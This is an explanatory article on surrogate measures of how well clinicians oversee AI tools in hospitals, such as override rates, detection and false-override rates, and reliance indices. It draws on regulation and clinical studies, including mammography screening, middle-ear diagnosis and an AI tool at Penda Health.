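# Surrogate measures for the quality of human oversight of AI systems in clinical practice

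## What clinicians are asked to oversee, and why oversight is measured indirectly

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to warn that patients may be getting worse, to read scans and to write clinical notes. In most of these uses, a clinician makes the final decision. The clinician oversees the tool by checking its outputs, to stop the wrong ones and use the right ones. Regulators and hospitals rely on this check as a safeguard but can seldom observe it directly, so they use indirect measures, such as how often clinicians disagree with a tool or how long they look at its output.

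Suppose a family doctor sees a woman with high blood pressure, and software listens to the visit and drafts the note. The draft lists a tablet that she said she had stopped taking. The doctor opens the draft and signs it forty seconds later without changing anything. The signature shows who takes responsibility for the text, but not whether the doctor checked it. The uncorrected error is some evidence that the doctor didn't, but careful readers also miss things, and nobody outside the room knows that the line is wrong. If the draft had been correct, a doctor who read every line and a doctor who read none would have left much the same record.

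### Three kinds of output

Most clinical AI tools give the clinician one of three kinds of output, which are an alert or risk score, a classification of an image or signal, or a drafted text. Checking each kind is a different job.

An alert or risk score reduces a patient's record to a warning or a number, such as the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinician cannot redo the calculation, so checking it means going back to the patient to see whether the fever is new, the blood result is current, or something harmless explains the fast pulse. It also means watching for patients the tool does not flag. This matters because such tools can perform poorly. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, cites a sepsis model already in hospital use that scored 0.63 when outside researchers tested it, on a scale where 0.5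 is no better than chance and 1.0 means every sick patient is ranked above every well one.

When an AI tool produces a classification, such as a mark on a mammogram or a label on a heart tracing, the clinician usually has the same evidence and can check the tool by reading that evidence independently. This second reading is most useful when the clinician forms a view before seeing the tool's output.

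Drafted text is the hardest of the three to oversee. A note or a reply to a patient contains dozens of statements, some right and some wrong, and its worst fault may be an omission. The clinician has to check the draft against the record and their own memory of the conversation, and may be the only person who remembers it.

The rules also differ. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) observes that hospitals often develop their own emergency-department risk scores, which no regulator covers; that diagnostic AI in radiology counts as medical device software; and that the generative AI in primary care is often a general-purpose product outside medical regulation.

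The same article describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides the tool, meaning that the final decision departs from its output, the doctor must document and justify that decision, and if the tool was right, the patient is diagnosed late and the doctor faces liability. The doctor therefore has an incentive to accept the flag even when their own reading is sound.

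Oversight can therefore fail in two ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The opposite error is to reject good output because of distrust, habit or too many earlier false alarms. Sánchez found evidence of automation bias in experiments where readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were incorrect. Rejection of good output is harder to identify. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Doctors may have rejected good advice, or they may have asked questions that didn't elicit it, and the scores alone don't show which. A measure that rewards disagreement with the machine would detect automation bias but encourage clinicians to reject good output. The detection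 rate, which is the share of wrong outputs a clinician overrides, therefore needs to be reported with the share of correct outputs they override.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a tool, and the deployer, which uses it. A hospital is normally a deployer. Both have duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most clinical AI, according to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026).

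The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names.

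The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's duties. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must report this and suspend use. It must keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. As an employer, it must also tell affected workers and their representatives before it brings such a system into the workplace.

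These requirements do not bind hospitals yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both articles. They apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which are uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency patient triage. They apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Most medical devices with AI are in the second group. Guidance written before July, including that of Dennstädt and colleagues, gives August 2026 as the deadline.

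A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A scan-reading tool that a private clinic buys in 2027 and never substantially alters could therefore stay outside Articles 14 and 26 indefinitely. The note-drafting software in the family doctor's surgery may also fall outside them, because whether it counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer declares.

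Neither article states how many errors an overseer should catch or how to measure how many they do catch. A hospital could train its staff and store its logs and still not know whether its doctors read what they sign. The AI Act also makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this focus deals inadequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a doctor who knows about automation bias may still miss errors with sixty drafts to sign before going home.

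In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a tool depends partly on the clinician's review. Federal law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them. The fourth requires the software to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when making decisions about a patient. The FDA therefore recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm and what data they used, and that the output flag problems such as missing or corrupted input values.

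Under the FDA's approach, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review anything. Software that analyses medical images or signals fails the first criterion and remains a device, no matter how clear its explanations are. In one FDA example, a program turns a radiologist's own findings into a proposed report summary with a diagnostic recommendation, which the radiologist should then review, revise and finalise. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against this program. If the program also analyses the image to produce the findings, it is a device subject to FDA oversight.

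As in Europe, the test concerns what the clinician is able to do, so a tool meets the fourth criterion if it makes review possible, whether or not anyone carries it out. The American position on generative AI is still forming. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it and invited comments on risk assessment, premarket evaluation and postmarket monitoring. In early November, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, care providers and manufacturers had submitted hundreds of comments.

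### Why patient outcomes do not settle the matter

Hospitals can rarely judge oversight by counting the patients harmed, although fewer should come to harm if clinicians catch the AI's mistakes. Breast screening shows why, even with its large numbers of participants and good follow-up.

The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, randomised more than 100,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two radiologists. Readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading. Interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, occurred in a further 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. They are the closest thing screening has to a record of missed cancers. At the trial's rates, if one radiologist reads 5,000 AI-supported mammograms in a year, about 40 of those women have cancer, and about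 eight of the cancers surface only later. Some of the eight were invisible on the image. In others the tool gave no warning and the radiologist saw nothing either, and in perhaps a few the radiologist dismissed a correct flag. These are too few cases a year to distinguish a vigilant reader from a careless one. Even with all the women in the trial, the estimate was imprecise, and the rate of interval cancers with AI support could have been from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it.

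Those eight answers also come months or years later, when the tool may have changed and the radiologist may have moved on. Many answers never come. When the endocrinologist accepts the AI's warning about the thyroid nodule, a biopsy follows and shows whether the warning was right. When the endocrinologist overrides it, there may be no biopsy, and nobody finds out unless a cancer is diagnosed later. The clinician's decision thus determines which outputs get a reference standard, the judgement or test result that counts as the correct answer. Drafted notes often have no reference standard because no one kept an independent account of the visit.

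Outcomes depend on many things besides oversight. Two colonoscopy trials in Sánchez's review compared doctors with and without a tool that points out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Without the tool, doctors found adenomas in 20.3% of patients in one trial and 40.4% in the other. Whatever mix of patients, equipment and skill caused it, a gap that large would hide any difference in how carefully the two groups check a tool's output. Outcomes also depend on the quality of the tool. An excellent tool can produce good results for doctors who accept everything it gives them, and their lack of oversight will show only when it fails.

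### Surrogate measures

Drug researchers have long faced a similar difficulty. If a trial would need many years to show whether a drug prevents strokes, they may track a surrogate endpoint such as blood pressure, which they can record sooner and expect to change with the outcome. A surrogate measure of oversight is likewise something easy to record that stands in for the quality of a clinician's checking.

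Surrogates can mislead badly. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with many extra heartbeats died more often, and they prescribed drugs to suppress the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to reduce. Judged by the surrogate, the treatment had worked in every patient. But of some 1,500 patients, split almost equally between the drugs and placebo, 63 died on the drugs and 26 on placebo. Suppressing the extra beats with these drugs did not lower the risk of death, even though the beats were associated with it.

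Trials of clinical AI already use surrogates for patient outcomes. The share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds an adenoma is the main quality indicator for preventing bowel cancer. The AI tools raised this share from 20.3% to 29.1% in the first of the two trials and from 40.4% to 54.8% in the second, where the increase came mostly from growths under a centimetre across. Neither trial measured cancers or deaths.

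Surrogate measures are harder to validate for oversight than for drugs. In drug research, researchers can eventually count deaths and check whether the surrogate tracked them. There is no comparable count of a doctor's attention, so researchers must first create something to compare the surrogate with. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) add a conceptual difficulty in *Beyond Automation*. They argue that meaningful oversight requires competence and independent judgement as well as the formal presence of a human in the process, but computer logs record presence far more readily than judgement.

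The measures in use or under study differ mainly in how directly they measure checking. Many are by-products of ordinary work. Hospitals can compute an override rate, the share of all outputs that clinicians override, and for drafted text an edit rate, the share of words that the clinician changes before signing. They can also get review times, like the forty seconds in the family doctor's case, from the audit log, a time-stamped record of who opened, changed or signed what. Other measures concern the clinician more than the output. They include questionnaires about trust and attention, workload during checking, and how well the same people perform on the same cases without the tool. Experiments are more direct and more expensive. Researchers knowingly show clinicians incorrect AI output and count how much of it the clinicians fail to catch. A hospital can attempt something similar in live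 care by planting errors among real outputs, or by having a second clinician judge a sample of cases again without seeing either the AI's or the first clinician's conclusion.

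## Catching wrong outputs and keeping right ones

An AI output is either right or wrong, and the clinician either accepts or overrides it. That makes four possible results:

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician overrides |
|---|---|---|
| AI output right | Right output kept | Right output lost |
| AI output wrong | Error gets through | Error caught |

The bottom row gives the detection rate, d, and the top row gives the false override rate, f, which is the share of right outputs that the clinician overrides. A perfect overseer has a d of 100% and an f of zero. Either one alone is easy to achieve, since overriding every output gives a d of 100% and accepting every output gives an f of zero.

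A hospital's computers usually record how many AI outputs clinicians accepted and how many they overrode, but not which outputs were wrong. Somebody has to establish that separately, and experts may disagree about it.

### From d and f to the override rate and final accuracy

Let a be the share of the tool's outputs that are right. Wrong outputs then make up 1 − a of the total, and the clinician overrides a share d of them. Right outputs make up a of the total, and the clinician overrides a share f of those. Adding the two gives

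override rate = (1 − a)d + af

A perfect overseer's override rate is therefore 1 − a, the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong. If 90% of a tool's alerts are false, a perfect clinician overrides 90% of them.

Final accuracy, the share of decisions that end up right, needs one more quantity. A doctor may see that the AI has mislabelled a heart tracing and then replace the label with another wrong one. Let r be the share of caught errors that the clinician replaces with the right answer. Then

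final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)dr

The first term covers right outputs that the clinician kept, and the second covers wrong outputs that the clinician caught and corrected. When only two answers are possible, such as "fracture" and "no fracture", r is 1.

The formula assumes that overriding a right output always leads to a wrong decision. This is true for a yes-or-no diagnosis but often not for treatment, where a doctor may replace a suitable antibiotic with another that works just as well. In such cases the formula underestimates the final accuracy, and f counts some harmless preferences as mistakes.

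Now take a tool that gives 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and two clinicians who each override 50 of them.

| | Wrong outputs overridden (of 50) | Right outputs overridden (of 950) | Override rate | d | f | Final accuracy if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 40 | 10 | 5% | 80% | 1.1% | 98.0% |
| Clinician B | 2 | 48 | 5% | 4% | 5.1% | 90.4% |

Both have an override rate of 5%, the same as a perfect overseer. But A lets 10 errors through, while B lets through 48. B does about as well as someone who overrides every twentieth output without looking at it. Patients would be better off if the hospital blindly followed the tool, which is right 95% of the time, than they are with B.

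Even with the rows filled in, the estimate of d is imprecise when wrong outputs are rare. Catching 40 of 50 errors gives a d of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. Catching four of five also gives 80%, but the interval runs from about 38% to 96%.

Drafted text fits the table less well because each statement in a note has to count as an output. Omissions aren't statements, so they can be counted only if somebody first lists what the note should have contained.

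### Ability and readiness

Clinicians can differ in d because some are better at recognising errors or because some are more willing to override the AI. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI. It uses "sensitivity" for the ability to detect errors and "response bias" for the tendency to report an error on given evidence.

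In signal detection theory, every output makes the clinician suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs raise more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap because some errors look plausible and some right answers look odd. The clinician overrides an output when suspicion passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups are in the suspicion they raise, and response bias is where the threshold is set.

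If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs, the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations, is z(d) − z(f). The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The distance is 0.84 + 2.31, or about 3.1, for clinician A. For clinician B it is −1.75 + 1.64, or about −0.1, which is effectively no ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

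Suppose A's sensitivity stays the same and only the threshold moves. If A becomes reluctant to override and catches just half the errors, A wrongly overrides only about one of the 950 right outputs. The override rate falls to 2.6% and final accuracy to 97.4%. If A becomes more suspicious and catches 95% of the errors, A wrongly overrides about 63 right outputs. The override rate rises to 11%, and final accuracy drops to 93.5%, below the tool's own 95%. So a hospital that tells its staff to challenge the AI more often can raise d and still end up with more wrong decisions. That may be acceptable if the extra errors caught are missed cancers and the extra false overrides only lead to a second scan, but the accuracy formula weights all wrong decisions equally.

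Raising sensitivity is harder, because it depends on the information the clinician has. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for oversight that also treats monitoring as signal detection, lists obstacles to noticing the relevant cues, including badly designed interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation or training. Some errors have no cues. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from random ones with no identifiable pattern. If all of a tool's errors were random, checking case by case would add nothing, and the best policy would be to follow the tool always or never, depending on whether the tool or the person is more accurate on average.

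### What a first opinion adds

The four-cell table records only what the clinician does after seeing the output. When a radiologist accepts a correct mark on a mammogram, the table uses the same cell whether the radiologist had already found the lesion, had missed it and was persuaded by the mark, or never examined the mammogram. Having the radiologist write down a diagnosis before seeing the mark would distinguish the first case from the second.

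Schemmer and colleagues argue for recording a person's first opinion because, without it, nobody can know whether someone who followed correct advice judged it well or merely happened to agree with it. It also matters ethically whether the AI led someone to make an error or whether they would have made it anyway.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), thirteen clinicians, from junior residents to professors of otology, first read 100 still images of eardrums without the AI's answers. They decided whether each showed chronic otitis media (here, a visible hole in the eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind it) or neither. Three months later they read the same images in a different order with the AI's answers beside them. The AI was right on 95 of the 100.

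That produced 1,300 pairs of readings. In 801 of them, the clinician had given the AI's answer before ever seeing it. In the other 499 the first diagnosis differed from the AI's, and these cases show most about how clinicians handled the advice:

| After an initial disagreement | Readings | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician accepted the AI's answer | 395 | 379 (96%) |
| Clinician rejected the AI's answer | 104 | 33 (32%) |

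In this study, clinicians deferred to the AI in 79% of disagreements. That rate might seem complacent, but they were usually right to defer, and when they kept their own diagnosis it was usually wrong. Across all 1,300 pairs, 384 wrong diagnoses became right and 46 right ones became wrong, raising accuracy from 64.1% to 90.1%.

The residents' results show that the rejection rate is a weak measure of oversight on its own. When they disagreed with the AI, senior and junior residents rejected its answer at similar rates (16% and 20%). But 14 of the seniors' 30 rejections (47%) led to a correct diagnosis, compared with 8 of the juniors' 48 (17%).

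Yi and colleagues don't report d or f, but their counts allow close estimates of both. The AI was wrong on five images and right on 95, so the thirteen readers saw 65 wrong outputs and 1,235 right ones. They overrode between 40 and 49 of the wrong outputs, so d was between 62% and 75%. They also overrode about 100 of the right ones, so f was about 8%.

In 33 of the 46 lost diagnoses, the clinician's first diagnosis had matched the AI's correct answer, so wrong AI advice cannot explain the change. Yi and colleagues think these changes probably reflect the ordinary inconsistency of people who read the same image twice, months apart. Automation bias could explain at most the other 13. Everyone read the images without the AI first, so some of the improvement could also come from three more months of experience or from remembering the images. The images were also easier than those seen in a clinic,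 because the set included only images on which two otologists had fully agreed, which probably removed the hardest ones.

A shorter gap would give a truer first opinion, and in many experiments clinicians state theirs seconds before they see the AI's answer. But having to commit to a diagnosis makes them examine the case, a step they may skip when they are in a hurry and the answer is already on the screen. Such experiments may therefore make everyday oversight look better than it is. The method hardly works for drafted notes, since a doctor who has already written a full note has no use for the draft.

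### Measures of reliance and influence

Once there is a first opinion, three digits can describe each case: whether the first opinion, the AI and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). The code 011 means that the clinician was wrong, the AI was right and the clinician ended up right. Writing n(011) for the number of such cases, Schemmer and colleagues define two measures:

relative AI reliance = n(011) / [n(011) + n(010)]

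relative self-reliance = n(101) / [n(101) + n(100)]

Relative AI reliance is how often people who were initially wrong accepted correct AI advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people who were initially right kept their answer despite wrong advice. In the middle-ear study, these rates were about 85% and 70%, respectively. Both measures exclude cases where the clinician and the AI agreed from the start.

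Because of that omission, a clinician can score perfectly on relative self-reliance and still miss most wrong outputs. Suppose a clinician meets 50 wrong outputs, has the right answer beforehand in 10 cases and keeps it in all 10, but makes the same mistake as the AI in the other 40. Relative self-reliance is 100%, but d is only 20%, and 40 patients get the wrong diagnosis. It is useful to know that the clinician doesn't abandon right answers, but judging whether a safeguard works requires d, which reflects the clinician's competence as well as their firmness.

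Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each person gave a verdict on 16 reviews, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their own. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, a result of borderline statistical significance, and relative self-reliance stayed at about 70%. People followed more of the AI's correct advice without clearly following more of its wrong advice, as would be expected if they had become better at telling the two apart.

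*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a newer experiment on explanations, found a different result. Written explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. Explanations made people follow the AI more, and this effect did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. That looks more like a lower threshold for accepting advice than a better ability to tell right advice from wrong. Such a shift can raise the overall score when the AI is right most of the time.

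Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, use all eight of the three-digit patterns. They measure automation bias by comparing how often wrong advice misled people who were right with how often those people resisted it. Self-anchoring bias, their term for clinging to one's own mistaken view, compares how often people who were wrong rejected correct advice with how often they took it. Both are odds ratios, where the odds of a pattern are its count divided by the count of all other cases:

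automation bias = odds(100) / odds(101)

self-anchoring bias = odds(010) / odds(011)

A value well above 1 is a sign of bias. The paper also offers a single score for appropriate reliance, which is the share of all cases in which the clinician responded well to the advice:

appropriate reliance = [n(011) + n(101) + n(001) + n(111, more confident) + n(000, less confident)] / N

N is the number of recommendations. When the clinician and the AI agree throughout, the case counts only if the clinician's confidence moved in the right direction. The paper then corrects this score for chance with a measure of appropriate influence, 1 − (1 − R) / (1 − E), where R is the appropriate reliance score and E is the score expected if the clinician's decisions were unrelated to the AI's. A positive value means R is higher than expected by chance.

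Finally, the influence index measures whether the AI changed people's decisions, regardless of whether the AI was right. It is the AI's agreement with the final decision minus its agreement with the first opinion, both corrected for chance.

Campagner and colleagues applied these measures to four earlier studies, in which more than 300 clinicians gave a first opinion, saw an AI's answer and decided again.

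| Study | Final agreement with AI | Influence index | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.90 | 0.51 |
| Spine X-rays | 72% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Heart tracings | 79% | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Knee MRI scans | 71% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 6.94 | 0.28 |

Final agreement with the AI was almost the same in the X-ray and MRI studies, at 72% and 71%. But the orthopaedists reading X-rays had moved a long way towards the AI's answers, while the radiologists reading MRI scans agreed with the AI no more than they had before seeing its answers. Judged by their final decisions alone, the two groups would have seemed equally reliant on the AI. The X-ray study was very small, though, with seven readers and twelve images.

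The appropriate reliance score has a weakness that may explain some of the low MRI figure. A radiologist who is right, sees that the AI agrees and stays as confident as before earns no credit. A radiologist already at the top of the confidence scale cannot earn any, however sound their judgement.

The bias scores can also look good when oversight is reducing accuracy. By these formulas, the middle-ear clinicians score between 0.4 and 0.5 for automation bias and about 0.13 for self-anchoring, both well under 1. Yet they rejected about 100 right outputs and corrected fewer than 40 wrong ones. The self-anchoring score doesn't reflect this loss because it compares their rejections of good advice with the 379 times they accepted it, when the relevant comparison is with the few errors they corrected.

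Researchers have not settled on one set of measures or on what to call them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field, compares three schemes. When someone switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, this is called "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. According to the review, research on whether these measures are valid across different fields is still limited.

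### Two standards of success

None of these scores includes a threshold for adequate oversight. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, name two standards by which oversight might count as successful. The first is that the clinician and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the second is that they do no worse than the clinician unaided.

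In the middle-ear results, clinicians using the AI scored 90.1%, which meets the standard of improving on unaided clinicians, who scored 64.1%. It doesn't meet the standard of improving on the AI alone, which scored 95.0%, so the clinicians' involvement made the AI's results worse.

The opposite can happen when a tool is poor. Suppose the tool is right 60% of the time and the unaided clinician 80%. When using the tool, the clinician overrides 40% of its errors and 5% of its right answers. If r is 1, final accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 73%, which is better than the tool alone but worse than the clinician alone. Schlicker and colleagues saw this pattern in an experiment with heart sounds once the AI began to malfunction.

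Whether a clinician improves on the AI's accuracy depends as much on the tool as on the clinician. Under the final accuracy formula, the pair does better than the tool alone only when (1 − a)dr is greater than af, that is, when the clinician repairs more errors than they create. Clinician A manages this easily with a tool that is 95% accurate. With a tool that is 99% accurate, and d and f unchanged, final accuracy is 98.8%, so the pair does worse than the tool alone even though A still catches four errors in five.

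Requiring clinicians to do no worse with the AI than without it has a more serious flaw as a test of oversight, because a clinician can pass without checking anything. Anyone who had accepted every output in the middle-ear study would have scored 95.0%, far above the unaided 64.1%, with a d of zero. Schemmer and colleagues avoid this flaw by requiring the person and AI together to outperform either one alone. Their own participants did not meet this requirement. They were right on 54% to 56% of the hotel reviews with the AI's advice, about the same as without it.

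Whether a pair could have done better depends on how much the clinician's knowledge differs from the AI's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore adds a further benchmark, the performance achievable by making the best use of the information in both predictions. The middle-ear study allows a cruder ceiling. If the clinicians had always picked correctly between their own first diagnosis and the AI's, they would have been right about 98% of the time. No real reader could do that, but the clinicians' first diagnoses were right in some cases the AI got wrong, so there was room to beat the AI's 95%.

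## Override and acceptance rates

A careful clinician and a careless one can have the same override rate, and therefore the same acceptance rate, which is its complement. Hospitals are still tempted to use these rates because they can easily compute them from existing electronic records.

### How the definition changes the rate

Two hospitals can get very different override rates from the same behaviour if they use different denominators. Suppose a tool checks 1,000 visits and raises one warning in each of 200 visits, and clinicians leave 100 of those warnings unresolved. The override rate is 50% if the hospital divides by warnings and 10% if it divides by visits.

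One decision can also count as several overrides. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied prescribing alerts in two Riyadh hospitals. A doctor there who prescribed a nine-milligram dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, as tablets of different strengths could trigger several duplicate-drug alerts. The software produced more than three alerts per drug order for inpatients and fewer than 0.4 per order for outpatients.

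The denominator of an override or acceptance rate should include only outputs that someone saw in time. Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026) propose in *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* that hospitals log separately whether the patient was eligible, whether the tool was working, whether its output appeared on the clinician's screen, and what the clinician did. A hospital that does not log whether the output appeared may count a warning that was never shown as rejected by the clinician.

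Partial acceptance is harder to classify. If an alert advises halving a dose and the doctor cuts it by a quarter, one log may record an acceptance because the order changed, and another an override because the doctor didn't do what the alert advised. A doctor may also keep the order and act on the warning in some other way. Slight, Seger and colleagues examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in American primary care in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013). In about three out of five, the doctor claimed to be following the advice, giving the reason as either "will monitor as recommended" (44% of overrides) or "will adjust dose as recommended" (17%).

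Some of the acceptances recorded in alert logs are soon reversed. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae et al., 2022) reviewed the charts behind 382 drug alerts in a Seoul emergency department. The log recorded 200 overrides and 182 acceptances, but many doctors had changed or deleted the order and then prescribed the same thing again. Counting an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override raised the number of overrides to 355, so at least 155 of the 182 logged acceptances had not lasted. The 48-hour rule may be slightly too strict, since a new blood result can justify a dose that was unsafe the day before.

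The Seoul alerts were also passive. They appeared as a line of text beside the order and required no response. An order that went through unchanged counted as an override, whether the doctor had disagreed with the warning or never noticed it. A pop-up that requires a click reduces this ambiguity, but doctors can click without reading it.

### What drug-safety alerts showed

The longest record of override rates comes from drug-safety alerts, which warn prescribers about allergies, interactions and unsuitable doses. The alerts in the Seoul, Riyadh and American studies came from fixed rules, so these systems are simpler than current AI tools, but the problem of interpreting the rate is the same.

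*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies published between 2000 and early 2019. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. In the studies that assessed appropriateness, researchers judged 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. For drug-interaction alerts, that share ranged from none to more than 80%. Only five of the 23 studies examined harm to patients, and all five reported more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

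The override rate at the two Riyadh hospitals is near the top of that range. Their software generated 4.4 million alerts between June 2015 and December 2017, and doctors overrode 95.2% of them. Alsaidan and colleagues assessed 307 overrides and judged 79.5% appropriate, although 80% of the 307 alerts had fired as their rules specified. An alert can therefore follow its rules and still deserve an override, for example when a patient intentionally takes two strengths of the same drug. Duplicate-drug alerts made up 80% of the total, but the sample included similar numbers of most alert types, so 79.5% is not an estimate for all 4.2 million overrides.

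Slight and colleagues studied a system whose owners had already removed many false alarms. From 2009 to 2011, it produced 24,849 drug interaction alerts that doctors could override, and doctors accepted 40% of them. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides and judged 68.2% appropriate. Most of the rest involved drug combinations that can cause serious harm, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. However, the sample consisted of eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the typical doctor's overrides may have been appropriate more often.

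Park and colleagues provide the fullest picture because they judged both the alerts and the responses:

| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode it | Could not be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically relevant alert | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alert | 8 | 340 | 6 |

Of the 382 alerts, 28 were relevant. A perfect overseer would have overridden the other 354, or 92.7%. The doctors overrode 355, or 92.9%, which is almost the ideal rate, but they dismissed more than half of the relevant alerts. If irrelevant alerts count as wrong outputs, the detection rate d was 96% and the false override rate f was 54%.

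These figures are rough. The 54% is based on only 28 alerts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 70%. Park and colleagues deliberately chose alerts that doctors often overrode. The reviewers agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant, and less on whether the doctor had responded well.

Even so, the high rate mainly reflects poor alerts, which the hospital should fix first. The 15 missed warnings are still not harmless, but Park and colleagues think they may result from habit, because doctors who dismiss useless alerts all day may dismiss a useful one too.

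The override rate is also a poor guide to whether such a repair has worked. If the Riyadh hospitals switched off duplicate-drug alerts and doctors treated the others as before, they would see 80% fewer alerts, but the override rate would rise from 95.2% to 96.9%.

### Warnings left in red at Penda Health

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports how clinicians at Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, responded to an AI tool during ordinary work. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most patients there. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes as they write them. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

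The tool shows green when it finds no problem and yellow for a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red marks a safety-critical concern and produces a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. The clinician can then keep or change the decision, and a change triggers a new check. Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the final check was red in at least one category, such as diagnosis or treatment.

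Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran silently and logged the warnings it would have shown. At first the left-in-red rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the visible warnings were making little difference. By the end, the rate had fallen to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

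In the silent group, where nobody could see the warnings, about 60% of visits ended without a red warning, compared with 80% when clinicians could see them. The tool therefore accounted for a difference of about 20 visits in every 100. Without the silent group, Penda might have concluded that its clinicians were resolving the problems in 80% of visits.

Inattention was only one possible reason for the poor start. The tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda made the tool faster, asked clinicians to write notes during the visit, coached them and showed them how their left-in-red rates compared with their colleagues' rates.

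Care also improved. In the main study period, physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits where clinicians had the tool. In the first month, the differences were 6% and 4%, both small enough to be due to chance. These results are encouraging for the measure, but Penda changed so many things at once that the improvement can't be credited to the resolved warnings alone.

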